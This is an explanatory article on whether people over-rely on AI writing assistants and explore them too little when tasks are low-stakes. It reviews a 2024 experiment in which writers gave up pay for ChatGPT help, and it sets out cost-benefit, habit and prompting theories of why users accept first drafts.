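# Overreliance on AI writing assistance in low-stakes tasks, and why users may not explore what the tools can do

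## What the claim says and how its terms are defined

An AI writing assistant is a tool that edits or produces text on request, using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Many of the tasks people give it are small. For example, an office worker might need to tell six colleagues that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday. She types a one-line instruction, glances at the four polite sentences the tool produces, and sends them. The message is longer than necessary and does not sound much like her, but nobody minds, and she does the same with another email the next week.

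The claim about overreliance in low-stakes writing has three parts. When little depends on a text, people care less about the undesirable effects of letting AI write it, such as blandness or the loss of their own voice. They also have less reason to learn what else the tool can do, which instructions get better results, and where it tends to fail. If they repeat this over hundreds of small tasks, they may come to depend on the tool and lose some of their ability to write without it.

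*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people may care less and explore less when the stakes are low. In its experiment, people gave up pay to get AI help, and gave up the most for the kind of help with the most drawbacks. The paper offers low stakes as one of several possible explanations, but the experiment did not vary the stakes, so this is a conjecture, and the paper words it as one. The paper also speculates that with more at risk, people might put quality ahead of speed and value AI drafting less, although writers with very little confidence in themselves might value it more.

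The idea about dependence and skill loss comes from another source, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and found the task so simple that "I just never thought about it". The researchers granted that such tasks may not need critical thought, but worried that people who think hard only when the stakes are high get too little practice and may find the ability weakened when they need it. They took this argument from older research on automation and did not test it, since they did not measure anyone's ability over time. The concern has since spread well beyond that field. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists weaker critical thinking and memory among the risks of relying on AI tools.

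Some of the claim's three parts could be true and others false. For example, someone who has tried every feature of an AI assistant may still have it write all her emails, and her skill with it may make her lose writing practice faster.

### Editing and content generation

AI writing assistance can take the form of editing assistance, where the AI polishes text the person has written, or content generation assistance, where it writes new text, often a whole first draft, which the person may revise. Li and colleagues built a version of their software for each. In the editing version, participants sent their own sentences or paragraphs to ChatGPT, which had a hidden instruction to write nothing new. In the content generation version, ChatGPT wrote the first draft from the topic alone, and participants could then ask for changes and combine the result with their own writing.

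The email about the meeting is a case of content generation. If the office worker had written it herself and asked the tool to check the grammar, that would have been editing. The two are harder to tell apart outside an experiment, because a request to "make this sound better" can bring back sentences the writer never had in mind. Both involve cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, but a writer who asks only for editing still has to decide what to say and in what order.

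### Reliance, trust and dependence

Reliance means using the AI's output in one's own work. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, say that trust predicts reliance but is not the same thing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on tools for other reasons, such as saving time and reducing their workload. Those reasons matter a lot in low-stakes writing, where an office worker may use the AI's prose despite thinking it mediocre.

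A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a measure of reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, recommends separate scores for trust, reliance and dependency. A very high trust score does not show poor judgement, because the tool may deserve that trust. A better sign of judgement is whether a person's trust changes with evidence about how well the tool performs.

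Dependence is a lasting state in which a person finds it hard, or feels unable, to write without the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this pattern over time from overreliance, which is a failure of judgement in a particular instance. Either can occur without the other. For example, a writer can accept one bad draft and never use the tool again, or feel unable to write without an assistant whose drafts have all been good. Heavy delegation does not prove dependence either. Hossain and Nawmi note that a student may hand over a whole writing task without the emotional attachment and loss of control that some psychological scales count as dependence.

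### Losing a skill and never learning it

Skill loss is a decline in an ability that the person already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes it as the result of many acts of delegation that may each be reasonable and even efficient but together erode the skill. The claim about low-stakes writing needs a similar mechanism, since it isn't a mistake for the office worker to delegate any one of the week's emails.

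A learner who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill, which is a different risk from losing it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, treats the two separately. Researchers can detect skill loss by comparing a person's work with their earlier work. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier skilled work to compare, so researchers have to find similar people who learned without AI.

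In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), some practitioners reported putting less effort into maintaining their proofreading, correcting and summarising skills. Others had stopped trying to learn new skills, for lack of time, and gave the tasks that needed them to AI. Yet some put more effort into persuasive writing and storytelling, which looks more like a shift of attention than a general decline. Among the writers who tried out a storytelling tool for *Fabula* (2026), one said that "skills get lost", and another was glad that nothing like it had existed in their childhood. These are reports of effort and worry, and neither study tested the writers' abilities.

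People can also learn from AI help. One man in the survey by Lee and colleagues wrote a draft of an important email himself, studied every correction ChatGPT suggested, and said that his later emails needed less correcting.

### Why overreliance is hard to define in writing

Most research on overreliance has dealt with decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a doctor should accept an AI system's label of a scan as healthy or diseased. The definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) suit such decisions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling the two apart and acting accordingly. Reliance is then fairly simple to measure. Researchers can record a person's answer before and after the AI's advice and count how often the person switches. When the answer is a number, they can calculate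 the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves toward the AI's answer as a fraction of the distance between it and their first answer. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

None of this fits the email about the meeting, because the office worker had no first answer to switch from. The draft also contained dozens of choices, and she could have kept the greeting, cut the apology and changed the order. Hossain and Nawmi observe that academic writing involves no discrete recommendation to accept or reject, and no measure of correctness to show whether accepting it was right. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on AI text at several levels at once. A writer may adopt the direction of an argument while doubting one of its facts, and after several rounds of prompting it is hard to say whose idea a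 sentence was.

One way around the problem is to plant errors. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers asked people to list alternative uses for a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. Each participant's over-reliance score was the number of impossible suggestions they kept. The score is clear because the researchers put wrong answers into an open task, but it would not count a draft whose only fault is dullness.

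Overlap between the AI's text and the final text can be measured even when the AI makes no errors. In the strict sense, adoption is the share of the final text taken word for word from the AI's output. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, use the word more broadly for resemblance in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment, and they reserve "overreliance" for cases of demonstrated harm. They see cause for concern when writers do not know how far the AI has shaped their text, when copying defeats the purpose of the task (as in an essay meant to draw out a student's own reasoning), or when the text misrepresents what the writer thinks. The office worker adopted all of the AI's text, but none of these concerns seems to apply to her. High adoption does not prove inattention either, since a person who changes nothing may have read the draft carefully and found it right.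 Lee and colleagues make this point about studies that look only at the finished product.

Ibrahim and colleagues prefer to judge reliance by its results. Under their proposal, people overrely when they use the AI and don't get the outcome they wanted, and underrely when they fail without it but would have succeeded with it. This definition suits writing better, but it awkwardly counts people as overrelying even if they would also have failed without the AI. It also doesn't specify which outcome matters or when to measure it. The result of an email can be clear within days, while any effect on the writer's ability might take a year to appear.

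Overreliance here means accepting AI output that the person would have done better to change, check or reject. Lee and colleagues remark that accepting merely adequate text is not, strictly speaking, overreliance, because the text is not wrong. But merely adequate text is the usual case in low-stakes writing, so that stricter definition would exclude much of the subject. Whether the person would have done better also depends on the effort required. Ten minutes spent improving a message that nobody will read twice may be wasted, in which case it was sensible to accept the text after a quick glance.

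The same reasoning applies to under-exploration, which means trying fewer features, prompts or ways of working than would be worth the effort over all future uses. Spending an hour testing instructions makes no sense for someone with one email to write, but it probably does for someone with a thousand. Because people write those emails one at a time, though, the hour never seems worthwhile for the email at hand.

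### Three senses of "low stakes"

A task is usually called low-stakes when a poor result does the writer little harm, as with a routine email or a short paid exercise. The same text may still matter a good deal to its reader, or to the writer's abilities in ten years.

A flat note of congratulation matters little to the manager who sends it, but the employee may take it as a sign of whether the manager cares. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey in which Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon showed such messages to 1,100 professionals and told them how much AI had contributed. When the supervisor had used little AI, 83% judged the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had used a lot. Because the researchers disclosed the AI's share, the survey did not measure how often employees would notice it unprompted.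 Many readers may not notice, since *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is now widespread. The harm to the sender's reputation may therefore depend on whether readers are told about the AI use or suspect it.

The same gap exists in replies to patients, where the stakes are higher. A patient may decide whether to seek treatment based on an online message that may be one of dozens for the doctor that day. In the hospital pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians seldom used the AI's drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. This could be because they were concerned for the patient, or because the drafts were generally longer than their own replies and did not reliably save time.

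The effect on the writer's own ability is the hardest of the stakes to notice during a single task. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and replace one well-defined skill. They think language models are different, partly because the models still make mistakes and partly because writing is bound up with reasoning and judgement, so losing skill at writing might weaken those too. Mistakes are a minor concern for a routine email, which current models handle well. The concern about reasoning is more serious, and it applies however good the tool is.

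These stakes can differ within a single task. The manager's note matters to its reader, but writing it hardly affects the skill of a manager who has written well for thirty years. A student's ungraded practice paragraph has no real reader and no consequences as a text, but the student writes it entirely for the practice.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Experiments that vary rewards, penalties or the cost of asking the AI can test whether low stakes cause people to accept its output carelessly. If participants are assigned to conditions at random, differences in behaviour can be attributed to the conditions. However, such experiments usually change how much the text matters to its writer, and they are too short to reveal much about lasting skill. Usage records cover the ordinary work that experiments leave out. They can show whether people try new features or keep making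 one familiar request, but they seldom show what was at stake or whether an untried feature would have been useful enough to justify the effort.

Comparing texts written with and without AI reveals side effects such as homogenisation, in which texts by different people become more alike because the writers use the same AI. Researchers can also ask the writers whether they noticed the effect and, if so, whether they minded. Only noticing it and not minding fits the idea that people care less.

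The most direct evidence about skill is the unaided test, in which people do a task without AI after a period of using it. The test needs a measurement from before that period to establish a decline, and a comparison group to tie the decline to AI. Surveys reach far more people and can measure how dependent they feel, but a one-time survey cannot settle whether AI use or weaker skill came first, since weaker writers may use AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) states that one-time studies link heavier AI use with more offloading and lower critical-thinking scores but do not establish that anyone's skill has declined. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can at least show the order of events.

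Trials of remedies test whether a reminder, a delay or a lesson changes how people use the tool. A remedy can work without revealing the cause of the problem. For example, a forced pause may make people read a draft more carefully whether they had been rushing, had trusted the tool or had not cared about the result.

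## The 2024 pay experiment that gave rise to the claim

Li and colleagues presented the experiment behind the claim about low-stakes tasks in May 2024 at a conference on human-computer interaction. To measure how much people value AI help with writing, they had people choose between a job with that help and a job without it, and varied the pay.

### The choice between two jobs

The participants were 379 US workers on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each had up to 45 minutes to write 200 to 250 words. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write either an argumentative essay, on a topic such as a tax on junk food, or a short story, with a prompt such as one saying it had to include someone saying "Let's go for a walk".

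After seeing the topic, each participant chose between two job offers. One always paid $3 for writing alone, and the other paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT job came with editing assistance for 183 participants and content generation assistance for the other 196, so nobody chose directly between the two kinds of help. Before deciding, participants watched a two-minute video showing how the help worked, but they did not get to try it. They then did the job they had picked and filled in a survey.

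Everyone also received $2 for taking part and could win another $2 if other Prolific workers rated their text in the top 10% for its topic. Participants therefore had a small financial incentive to write well.

### Turning choices into a dollar value

Someone who chooses $2.50 for writing with AI over $3 for writing alone values the help at 50 cents or more, while someone who chooses the $3 values it at less. Each choice gives only an upper or lower limit, so Li and colleagues pooled everyone's choices and fitted a probit model, a standard statistical curve for either-or decisions.

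The model starts with the pay gap, Δw, which is the pay for the AI job minus $3. In its usual form, it gives the probability of choosing AI as

P(choose AI) = Φ(a + b × Δw)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero. a reflects how attractive the AI job is when both jobs pay the same, and b reflects how strongly people respond to money. The researchers estimated both from the participants' choices, then calculated the pay gap at which half the participants would choose AI. At that gap the expression in brackets is zero, so Δw = −a/b. Reversing the sign gives the value of the help in dollars.

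For content generation, participants were evenly split when the AI job paid $2.15 and writing alone paid $3, a gap of −$0.85. For editing, they were evenly split at a gap of only −$0.10. Participants were willing to give up 28% of the writing fee for content generation and about 3% for editing.

The method comes from labour economics. *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) used it on about 7,000 applicants to a call centre and found that the average applicant would take 8% less pay for the option of working from home. About a quarter of applicants were not paying attention to the job descriptions, and Mas and Pallais corrected their estimates for this. Li and colleagues instead dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, one of which asked participants which job they had just chosen. Mas and Pallais warn that an average can hide large differences, since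 most of their applicants placed no value on flexible hours and a few valued them highly. The $0.85 likewise describes someone in the middle, and some participants would have paid much more and others nothing.

Giving up 28% of the fee for content generation would reduce an average participant's hourly pay by only about 13%, because the AI help saved time. Li and colleagues estimated that this participant would take 13.7 minutes to write alone, earning $13.12 an hour for a $3 job. With content generation, the same person would take 11.3 minutes to earn $2.15, or $11.41 an hour, which is $1.71 less. For editing, the reduction was $0.42 an hour. At the rate for writing alone, the 2.4 minutes that content generation saved were worth about 52 cents, more than half of the 85 cents given up.

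The values varied a good deal with the task and the writer. To compare writers, Li and colleagues split participants at the median, first by confidence in the assigned kind of writing and then by familiarity with ChatGPT.

| Group | Essay, editing | Essay, content generation | Story, editing | Story, content generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | $0.17 | $0.45 | $0.06 | $1.24 |
| Less confident writers | $0.26 | $0.68 | $0.43 | $1.36 |
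| More confident writers | $0.08 | $0.17 | −$0.36 | $1.01 |
| Less familiar with ChatGPT | $0.27 | $0.80 | −$0.27 | $1.31 |
| More familiar with ChatGPT | $0.12 | $0.29 | $0.24 | $1.22 |

People valued content generation far more for stories than for essays, perhaps because they found it harder to invent a plot than to think of arguments about junk food. Confident writers valued every kind of help less, and would have wanted an extra 36 cents to accept editing help on a story. Each of these smaller groups contained only about 50 people, so the individual figures are rough.

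### What content generation cost the writers

After the task, participants rated the experience and their text on five-point scales. Li and colleagues compared people who used each kind of help with people who wrote alone, adjusting for age, education, pay, confidence and experience with ChatGPT.

Participants who used content generation rated their sense of ownership over what they submitted about 1.3 points lower for essays and 0.75 points lower for stories. Those writing essays also enjoyed the work less, felt less able to express themselves, took less pride in the result and thought it less distinctive. They were less willing to take responsibility if someone criticised the essay for misinformation, discrimination or invading privacy. Among story writers, this reluctance was clear only for misinformation.

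Texts from the content generation group were also more alike, for both essays and stories. The researchers measured this by using a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculating the distance between every pair of texts on the same topic. The design probably contributed to the similarity, because the software sent ChatGPT the same opening request for everyone with a given topic. People using ChatGPT at home would word their own requests, which might produce more varied drafts.

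Content generation also had benefits. Essay writers finished about 3.8 minutes sooner and found the work less demanding, and both essays and stories had fewer grammar and spelling mistakes. But editing also reduced mistakes and made essays less demanding, without any statistically clear drawback. The contrast between the two is slightly weaker than this suggests, though. Among story writers, willingness to take responsibility for misinformation was 0.39 points lower with editing and 0.45 points lower with content generation. Only the larger difference passed the stricter test the researchers used because they were making many comparisons.

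Overall, people gave up more than eight times as much pay for the kind of help that had more drawbacks. Li and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that the price people put on AI help may not match its "true value".

Part of the puzzle may arise because the experiment measured mistakes, coherence and similarity in the finished texts, but not how good readers thought they were. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, later showed texts from the same study to a new group of people. When readers did not know how the writers had used AI, essays written with content generation made up 63.6% of the top 10%, although they were only a third of all the essays.

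If readers like these decided the bonus, an essay written with content generation had about a 19% chance of winning it, compared with 3% for an essay written alone. With a $2 bonus, that difference is worth about 33 cents, which is most of the 45 cents essay writers were willing to give up. The writers could not have known these odds, but anyone who expected ChatGPT to write a better essay than they could had a good financial reason to use it. This argument works less well for stories, where people gave up the most pay, because the best stories written with content generation were not much better than the best of the others.

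### Three explanations for the puzzle

Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have inflated people's expectations of ChatGPT. As evidence, they cite participants' confidence about future writing with the same kind of help. People who had used content generation for a story gained more confidence than solo writers did about essays, emails and other kinds of writing, but not about stories. Perhaps they had discovered the tool's limits at the task they tried but still expected a lot from it at others. The pattern was much weaker among essay writers.

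If hype had driven up the price, people who knew ChatGPT well should have paid less. The table shows that they did for essays ($0.29 compared with $0.80), but hardly at all for stories ($1.22 compared with $1.31). A later experiment on AI-generated diagrams supports the idea that experience can lower expectations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people offered an average of 27 cents to use an AI tool after seeing it fail once in ten tries, but 21 cents after seeing it fail five times.

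Another possibility is that participants knew about the drawbacks but cared more about finishing quickly. This fits the essays well, since the 3.8 minutes saved were worth roughly 83 cents at the rate for writing alone, nearly twice what people gave up. It fits the stories only if people wrongly expected to save time, because content generation did not clearly make stories quicker or less demanding to write.

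The third explanation is that the stakes were low, and Li and colleagues describe two ways this could matter. People may have cared less about the drawbacks of content generation because the text was unimportant to them, which would have left speed as their main concern. This is a reason why the explanation about speed might be true. People may also have relied too heavily on ChatGPT's drafts and had "less motivation to fully explore how to best utilize the AI assistance".

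Participants chose their job before they had used the tool, so a lack of exploration during the task cannot explain why they were willing to pay so much for content generation. It could only have made the results worse, for example if they accepted a bland draft when a few more instructions would have produced a livelier one. It might therefore help to explain why content generation had so many drawbacks.

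Some evidence from outside the experiment fits the idea that people care less about the drawbacks when the stakes are low. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports interviews with 15 writers, who cared less about ownership in tasks such as routine emails. One said of an unimportant email, "I would give it almost all the work, honestly." For a very important project, the same writer would use AI only as an editor whose suggestions they could accept or reject. The researchers thought such choices could be deliberate, which suggests that some writers know what they are giving up.

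But people may care just as much about some drawbacks when the stakes are low. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 600 people to assign tasks to a human worker or an AI, and found that participants gave the worker's enjoyment more weight relative to accuracy when the stakes were low. If writers think about their own work in the same way, low stakes might make them less willing to use a tool that makes writing less enjoyable. However, the study was not about writing, and participants were considering someone else's enjoyment rather than their own.

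### What the experiment could not test

The researchers varied the pay for the AI job, which changed the price of the help but not the consequences of writing badly. Everyone could compete for the same $2 bonus, so the results cannot show whether low stakes made a difference. Later experiments, including *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), examine the effects of incentives more directly.

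Li and colleagues did not measure exploration either. Their software recorded each participant's exchanges with ChatGPT, but they did not report how many instructions people gave or how varied these were. They also did not report how much of ChatGPT's draft each person kept. Even these numbers would not have been enough to show that people explored too little, because someone who stops after one instruction may already have a good draft.

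Participants may also have been sensible to explore very little, since each could take part in the study only once and anything they learned about the software would have been of limited use afterwards. Even if they did explore very little, that would not show that people explore too little in their ordinary work.

The comparisons between kinds of help have a different weakness, which is that participants chose whether to use AI. The dollar values come from randomly assigned job offers, but the findings about ownership, responsibility and similarity compare people who made different choices. Someone who already felt little attachment to a paid essay might have been more likely to have ChatGPT write it, and would then have reported low ownership whether or not the AI caused it. The bias could also run the other way if people who care a great deal about ownership avoided content generation.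 Its effect on an average writer could then be larger than the study suggests.

Adjusting for confidence and experience with ChatGPT helps only partly, because it leaves out how much people already cared about ownership. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues say they do not intend to draw causal conclusions from directly comparing readers' ratings across the ways of writing, since writers chose which way to write. The same caution should apply to the drawbacks of content generation, and therefore to the puzzle that the low-stakes idea was meant to explain.

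The follow-up paper identifies the model as GPT-3.5-turbo, which dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. A better model might make content generation more valuable by saving more time and producing text that needs fewer corrections, but it would not necessarily make people feel that the text was their own. About two-thirds of the participants never used ChatGPT or used it no more than once a week, so many were judging something fairly new to them. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, Prolific workers may also care more about finishing quickly than people who write for pleasure, and a single session cannot show how habits or skills change over time.

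### What might happen at higher stakes

Li and colleagues predict that people would value content generation less when the stakes are higher, unless they are convinced that it would substantially improve the text. They also think people might value editing more, because people generally trust AI to correct mistakes and polish sentences. If so, the gap between $0.85 and $0.10 should shrink as the stakes rise. Other researchers could test this, but the paper's example of a high-stakes task, an important business proposal, also requires specialist knowledge. A fair test would have to raise the stakes while keeping the task the same.

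A simple way to do this would be to increase the bonus. But the readers' ratings suggest that the result could be the opposite of what Li and colleagues expect, at least for essays. Essays written with content generation had an advantage among readers who weren't told how the writers had used AI. With a $20 bonus, that advantage would be worth about $3.30, more than the entire fee for writing alone. A writer who expected it would have more reason to use content generation as the stakes rose. The advantage disappeared when readers knew how the writers had used AI, and the share of top places going to those essays fell from 63.6% to 24.5%. Higher stakes could therefore push writers towards content generation or away from it, depending on whether they think the AI writes better than they do and whether they expect readers to find out.

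## Theories of why people accept a first draft and stop exploring

Li and colleagues did not explain in detail why low stakes would make people accept drafts too readily and explore too little. Several theories could explain this, some of them decades older than ChatGPT. According to some, accepting a first draft is a reasonable decision about effort. Others attribute it to impatience, habit or difficulty knowing what to ask for, which might persist even when a text matters a great deal.

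### When a draft is worth checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, although researchers have often explained it as a mental bias that people can hardly avoid. They point out that people rarely pick an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, so people can evidently hold back when they have a reason to. In their account, people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves or checking the AI's answer against what they would gain, perhaps without being aware of it. They tend to rely on the AI when the gain doesn't seem worth the effort.

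Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but a simple rule captures the part about checking. Checking a draft is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the draft contains a flaw, d is the chance that a check would catch the flaw, L is the loss if the flaw is missed, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, and a quick check catches half of all flaws but takes 50 cents' worth of the writer's time (these numbers are invented). If a flaw in a routine email would cost the writer $4, checking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $4 = $0.20 on average, which is less than the check costs. If a flaw in a job application would cost $400, the same check saves $20 on average and is worth doing. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when a flaw would cost more than $10.

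The rule leaves out the time it takes to fix a flaw. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can hand tasks to AI, and assumes that a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. If rewriting the email would take $3 worth of time, catching a $4 flaw gains only $1, and the average benefit of checking falls from 20 cents to 5 cents. The model also assumes that the first few moments of checking find the most obvious errors, while deeper checking finds fewer and takes more effort, because it involves looking up facts or asking an expert. If so, a quick glance can be the right amount of checking for many texts.

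People can also decide not to use the AI's text. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers of research in the age of AI, who can trust a result, ignore it or pay to verify it. The same reasoning applies to drafts. Suppose a good draft saves $2 worth of work, a bad one does $4 worth of damage, and a perfect check costs 50 cents. Checking is then the best choice only if the chance that the draft is good lies between 25% and 87.5%. Below that range the writer should ignore the draft, and above it she should trust it. The range shrinks as checking gets more expensive, and it disappears when a check costs about $1.33, so the writer should then either trust the draft or ignore it. A writer who accepts some AI drafts unread and refuses to use AI for other texts may therefore be behaving consistently.

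People act on their beliefs about these quantities, and different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 55 of the 319 participants described skipping critical thought because the task was trivial, which amounts to a low L, and 83 cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, which usually amounts to a low p. If the stakes rise, someone who skipped checks because the text was unimportant should start checking, but someone who believes that the AI never makes mistakes still has no reason to check.

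Users may also accept a first draft because their effort is limited. *PA-User* (2026) describes simulated users who accept, verify or discard information according to their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The simulation gives medicine a stakes score of 0.95 and simple explanations of everyday questions a score of 0.20. When every score is zero, the simulated users accept everything, but this is an assumption of the simulation and not a finding about people. It is still plausible that people have a limited amount of effort for checking. An office worker might skip a worthwhile check at five o'clock because she has spent the day on more important ones.

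The cost-benefit account has some experimental support. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger bonuses reduced overreliance when people solved mazes with a simulated AI. But most writing, unlike a maze, has no single correct answer, and the researchers say they do not know how far their results apply to open-ended tasks.

### Why a finished draft is hard to set aside

AI might be expected to make people look at more versions of a text, because each version costs so little to produce. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, an economist's analysis of scholarly writing, shows how this would work. If a researcher has 40 hours to develop an argument, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can examine five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine 20. The number of versions is

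n = B / (production cost + checking cost)

where B is the total time available. Even if drafting were free, she could examine only 40 versions, because she would still need an hour to check each one.

Yet a good free draft also leaves less for the next version to improve, so stopping early is not in itself a sign of bias, as Fourie acknowledges. He argues that people may stop earlier than they would if they gave their future interests full weight. Economists call this present bias and represent it with a number β between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later benefits. A patient writer makes another attempt when the expected improvement is worth more than the effort, while a present-biased writer first multiplies the value of that improvement by β. If β is one half, she will spend a minute revising only if she expects more than two minutes' worth of later benefit.

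AI also gives a writer who makes no effort a plausible text instead of a blank page, and that text will stand unless she replaces it. Fourie says writing is "no longer a decision to produce, but a decision to reject". The draft acts as a default, and Fourie cites a review of 58 studies in which defaults shifted people's choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. Defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, so they may matter most for texts like the office worker's email, where the writer has no particular view.

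The first draft may also affect how a writer judges the alternatives. Fourie proposes that a writer who is unsure what she wants rates later versions more highly if they resemble the first. If that is right, asking the AI for five more versions might not help much, because she would tend to prefer whichever was most like the first. Fourie cites a related 1991 experiment in which engineers copied features of an example design, including flaws they had been warned about. He says that neither this effect on judgment nor the effect of impatience has been tested on scholars. His examples are also demanding pieces of research, and a writer may lose much less by settling for the first version of a routine email.

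### When a new way of working is worth trying

The benefits of checking a draft come from that draft alone. The benefits of learning a better way to use the tool are spread over every later task, so exploring needs a different calculation. A trial is worthwhile when

q × s × N > t

Here q is the chance that the trial leads to a better method, s is the time the method would save on each task, N is the number of future tasks, and t is the time the trial takes.

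In an invented example, the office worker could spend 10 minutes testing whether the tool can learn her style from some old emails. If there is a 20% chance that it works well enough to save her a minute on every email, the expected saving is 0.2 minutes per email. It would take 50 emails for the expected savings to make up for the 10 minutes. At five emails a day, she would reach that point in 10 working days and could expect to gain time after that.

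A user who judges one email at a time compares the 10 minutes it takes to try a new method with an expected saving of 12 seconds, so she never tries it. Present bias can also put off people who look ahead. If she gives later savings only half their value, she must expect to write 100 emails, instead of 50, for the trial to seem worthwhile.

Frequent updates to AI models change this calculation by limiting how long a lesson stays useful. If she writes 10 emails a week and an update makes her method obsolete after four weeks, she can use it only 40 times. Her expected saving is then eight minutes, less than the 10 she spent. What she learns about the tool's limits is especially likely to go out of date, since a task that one model can't do may be easy for the next. That gives her a reason to try again after an update, but each new trial takes time. Someone who stopped experimenting after an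 early disappointment may hold a low opinion of the tool long after it has improved. Some lessons last longer, such as finding out that drafts get better when she mentions who will read them, which should be useful with almost any model.

### Habits and the paradox of the active user

People neglected software features long before language models existed. In 1987, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, researchers at IBM, described the "paradox of the active user." People new to a program skip the manual because they want to get their work done, even though learning how the program works first would save them time overall. Experienced users face the same pressure, and many stop improving once they have a method that works, even if it is slow.

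Carroll and Rosson also argued that people interpret a new tool through ones they already know. Someone used to a typewriter understands part of a word processor immediately, but may never think to look for functions a typewriter lacks. An office worker might treat an AI writing assistant as a secretary who takes a request and returns a letter. She would have little reason to ask it for three objections her reader might raise, or for questions to help her decide what to say.

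The paradox resembles the calculation about exploring, except that people keep their attention on the task without calculating anything. It suggests that higher stakes might not help, because a person with an important report due in an hour has even less time to learn.

In 2004, Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray tried to explain why people keep using inefficient methods even when they know better ones. They found that the preferred methods tend to be general, so people can use them in many situations and get a lot of practice, and to consist of small steps that each produce a visible result, so people can see their progress. The more efficient method is often specific to one program and may require some planning before anything appears on the screen. Similarly, typists trained in a faster method tended to go back to looking at the keys once their main aim was to produce documents.

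Typing a request such as "write an email saying that the meeting has moved" works for almost any text in almost any AI tool, and a draft appears within seconds. Saving instructions about tone and length might be quicker in the long run, but the office worker has to find a menu, write something other than an email and wait for the next task to see whether it helped. If Fu and Gray are right, telling her about saved instructions may not be enough to make her use them.

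### Not knowing what to ask for

A person can be willing to explore but not know what to try. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models make this problem worse. Unlike a calculator, which has a button for each function, a chatbot offers an empty box that accepts almost any request, so users have to imagine what it could do and what a good result would look like. The paper calls the distance between a person's initial aim and an effective instruction the "gulf of envisioning".

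"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" divides the difficulty of envisioning a prompt and its output into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to define the task so that the model can do it. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output. The paper's main example is a retirement toast for Taylor. The easy request is "Write a toast for Taylor". A better one mentions that Taylor is a close friend who plays golf, and asks for five minutes of warm humour. To write the better request, the user has to plan the toast almost as if she were writing it herself, which is part of the work she wanted to avoid.

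Skipping the planning also makes the result harder to judge. A writer who has only stated the goal of Taylor's toast, without thinking about what it should contain, has nothing to compare the draft with. She will struggle to notice what is missing, or to say whether the AI could do better and how. In the rule for checking, d is lower for her, so checking is less worthwhile. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and then make small improvements, which is close to Fourie's point about first drafts.

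The researchers draw on theories of problem-solving and do not measure how often these gaps cause people to give up. They also accept that a brief request may be enough when someone only needs a satisfactory answer. More capable models can fill in some missing details by guessing, but the fact that Taylor plays golf has to come from the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core challenge and argues that people benefit from improvements in models only to the extent that they can use them.

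Prompting also requires people to monitor their own thinking, an ability psychologists call metacognition. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott et al., 2023) compares the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks, explain them and judge the results. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a respectful tone without thinking. To get the same tone from an AI tool, she may have to notice that she wants it and say so. She may also need to break the job into steps, such as combining her notes, condensing them into two paragraphs and then adjusting the tone.

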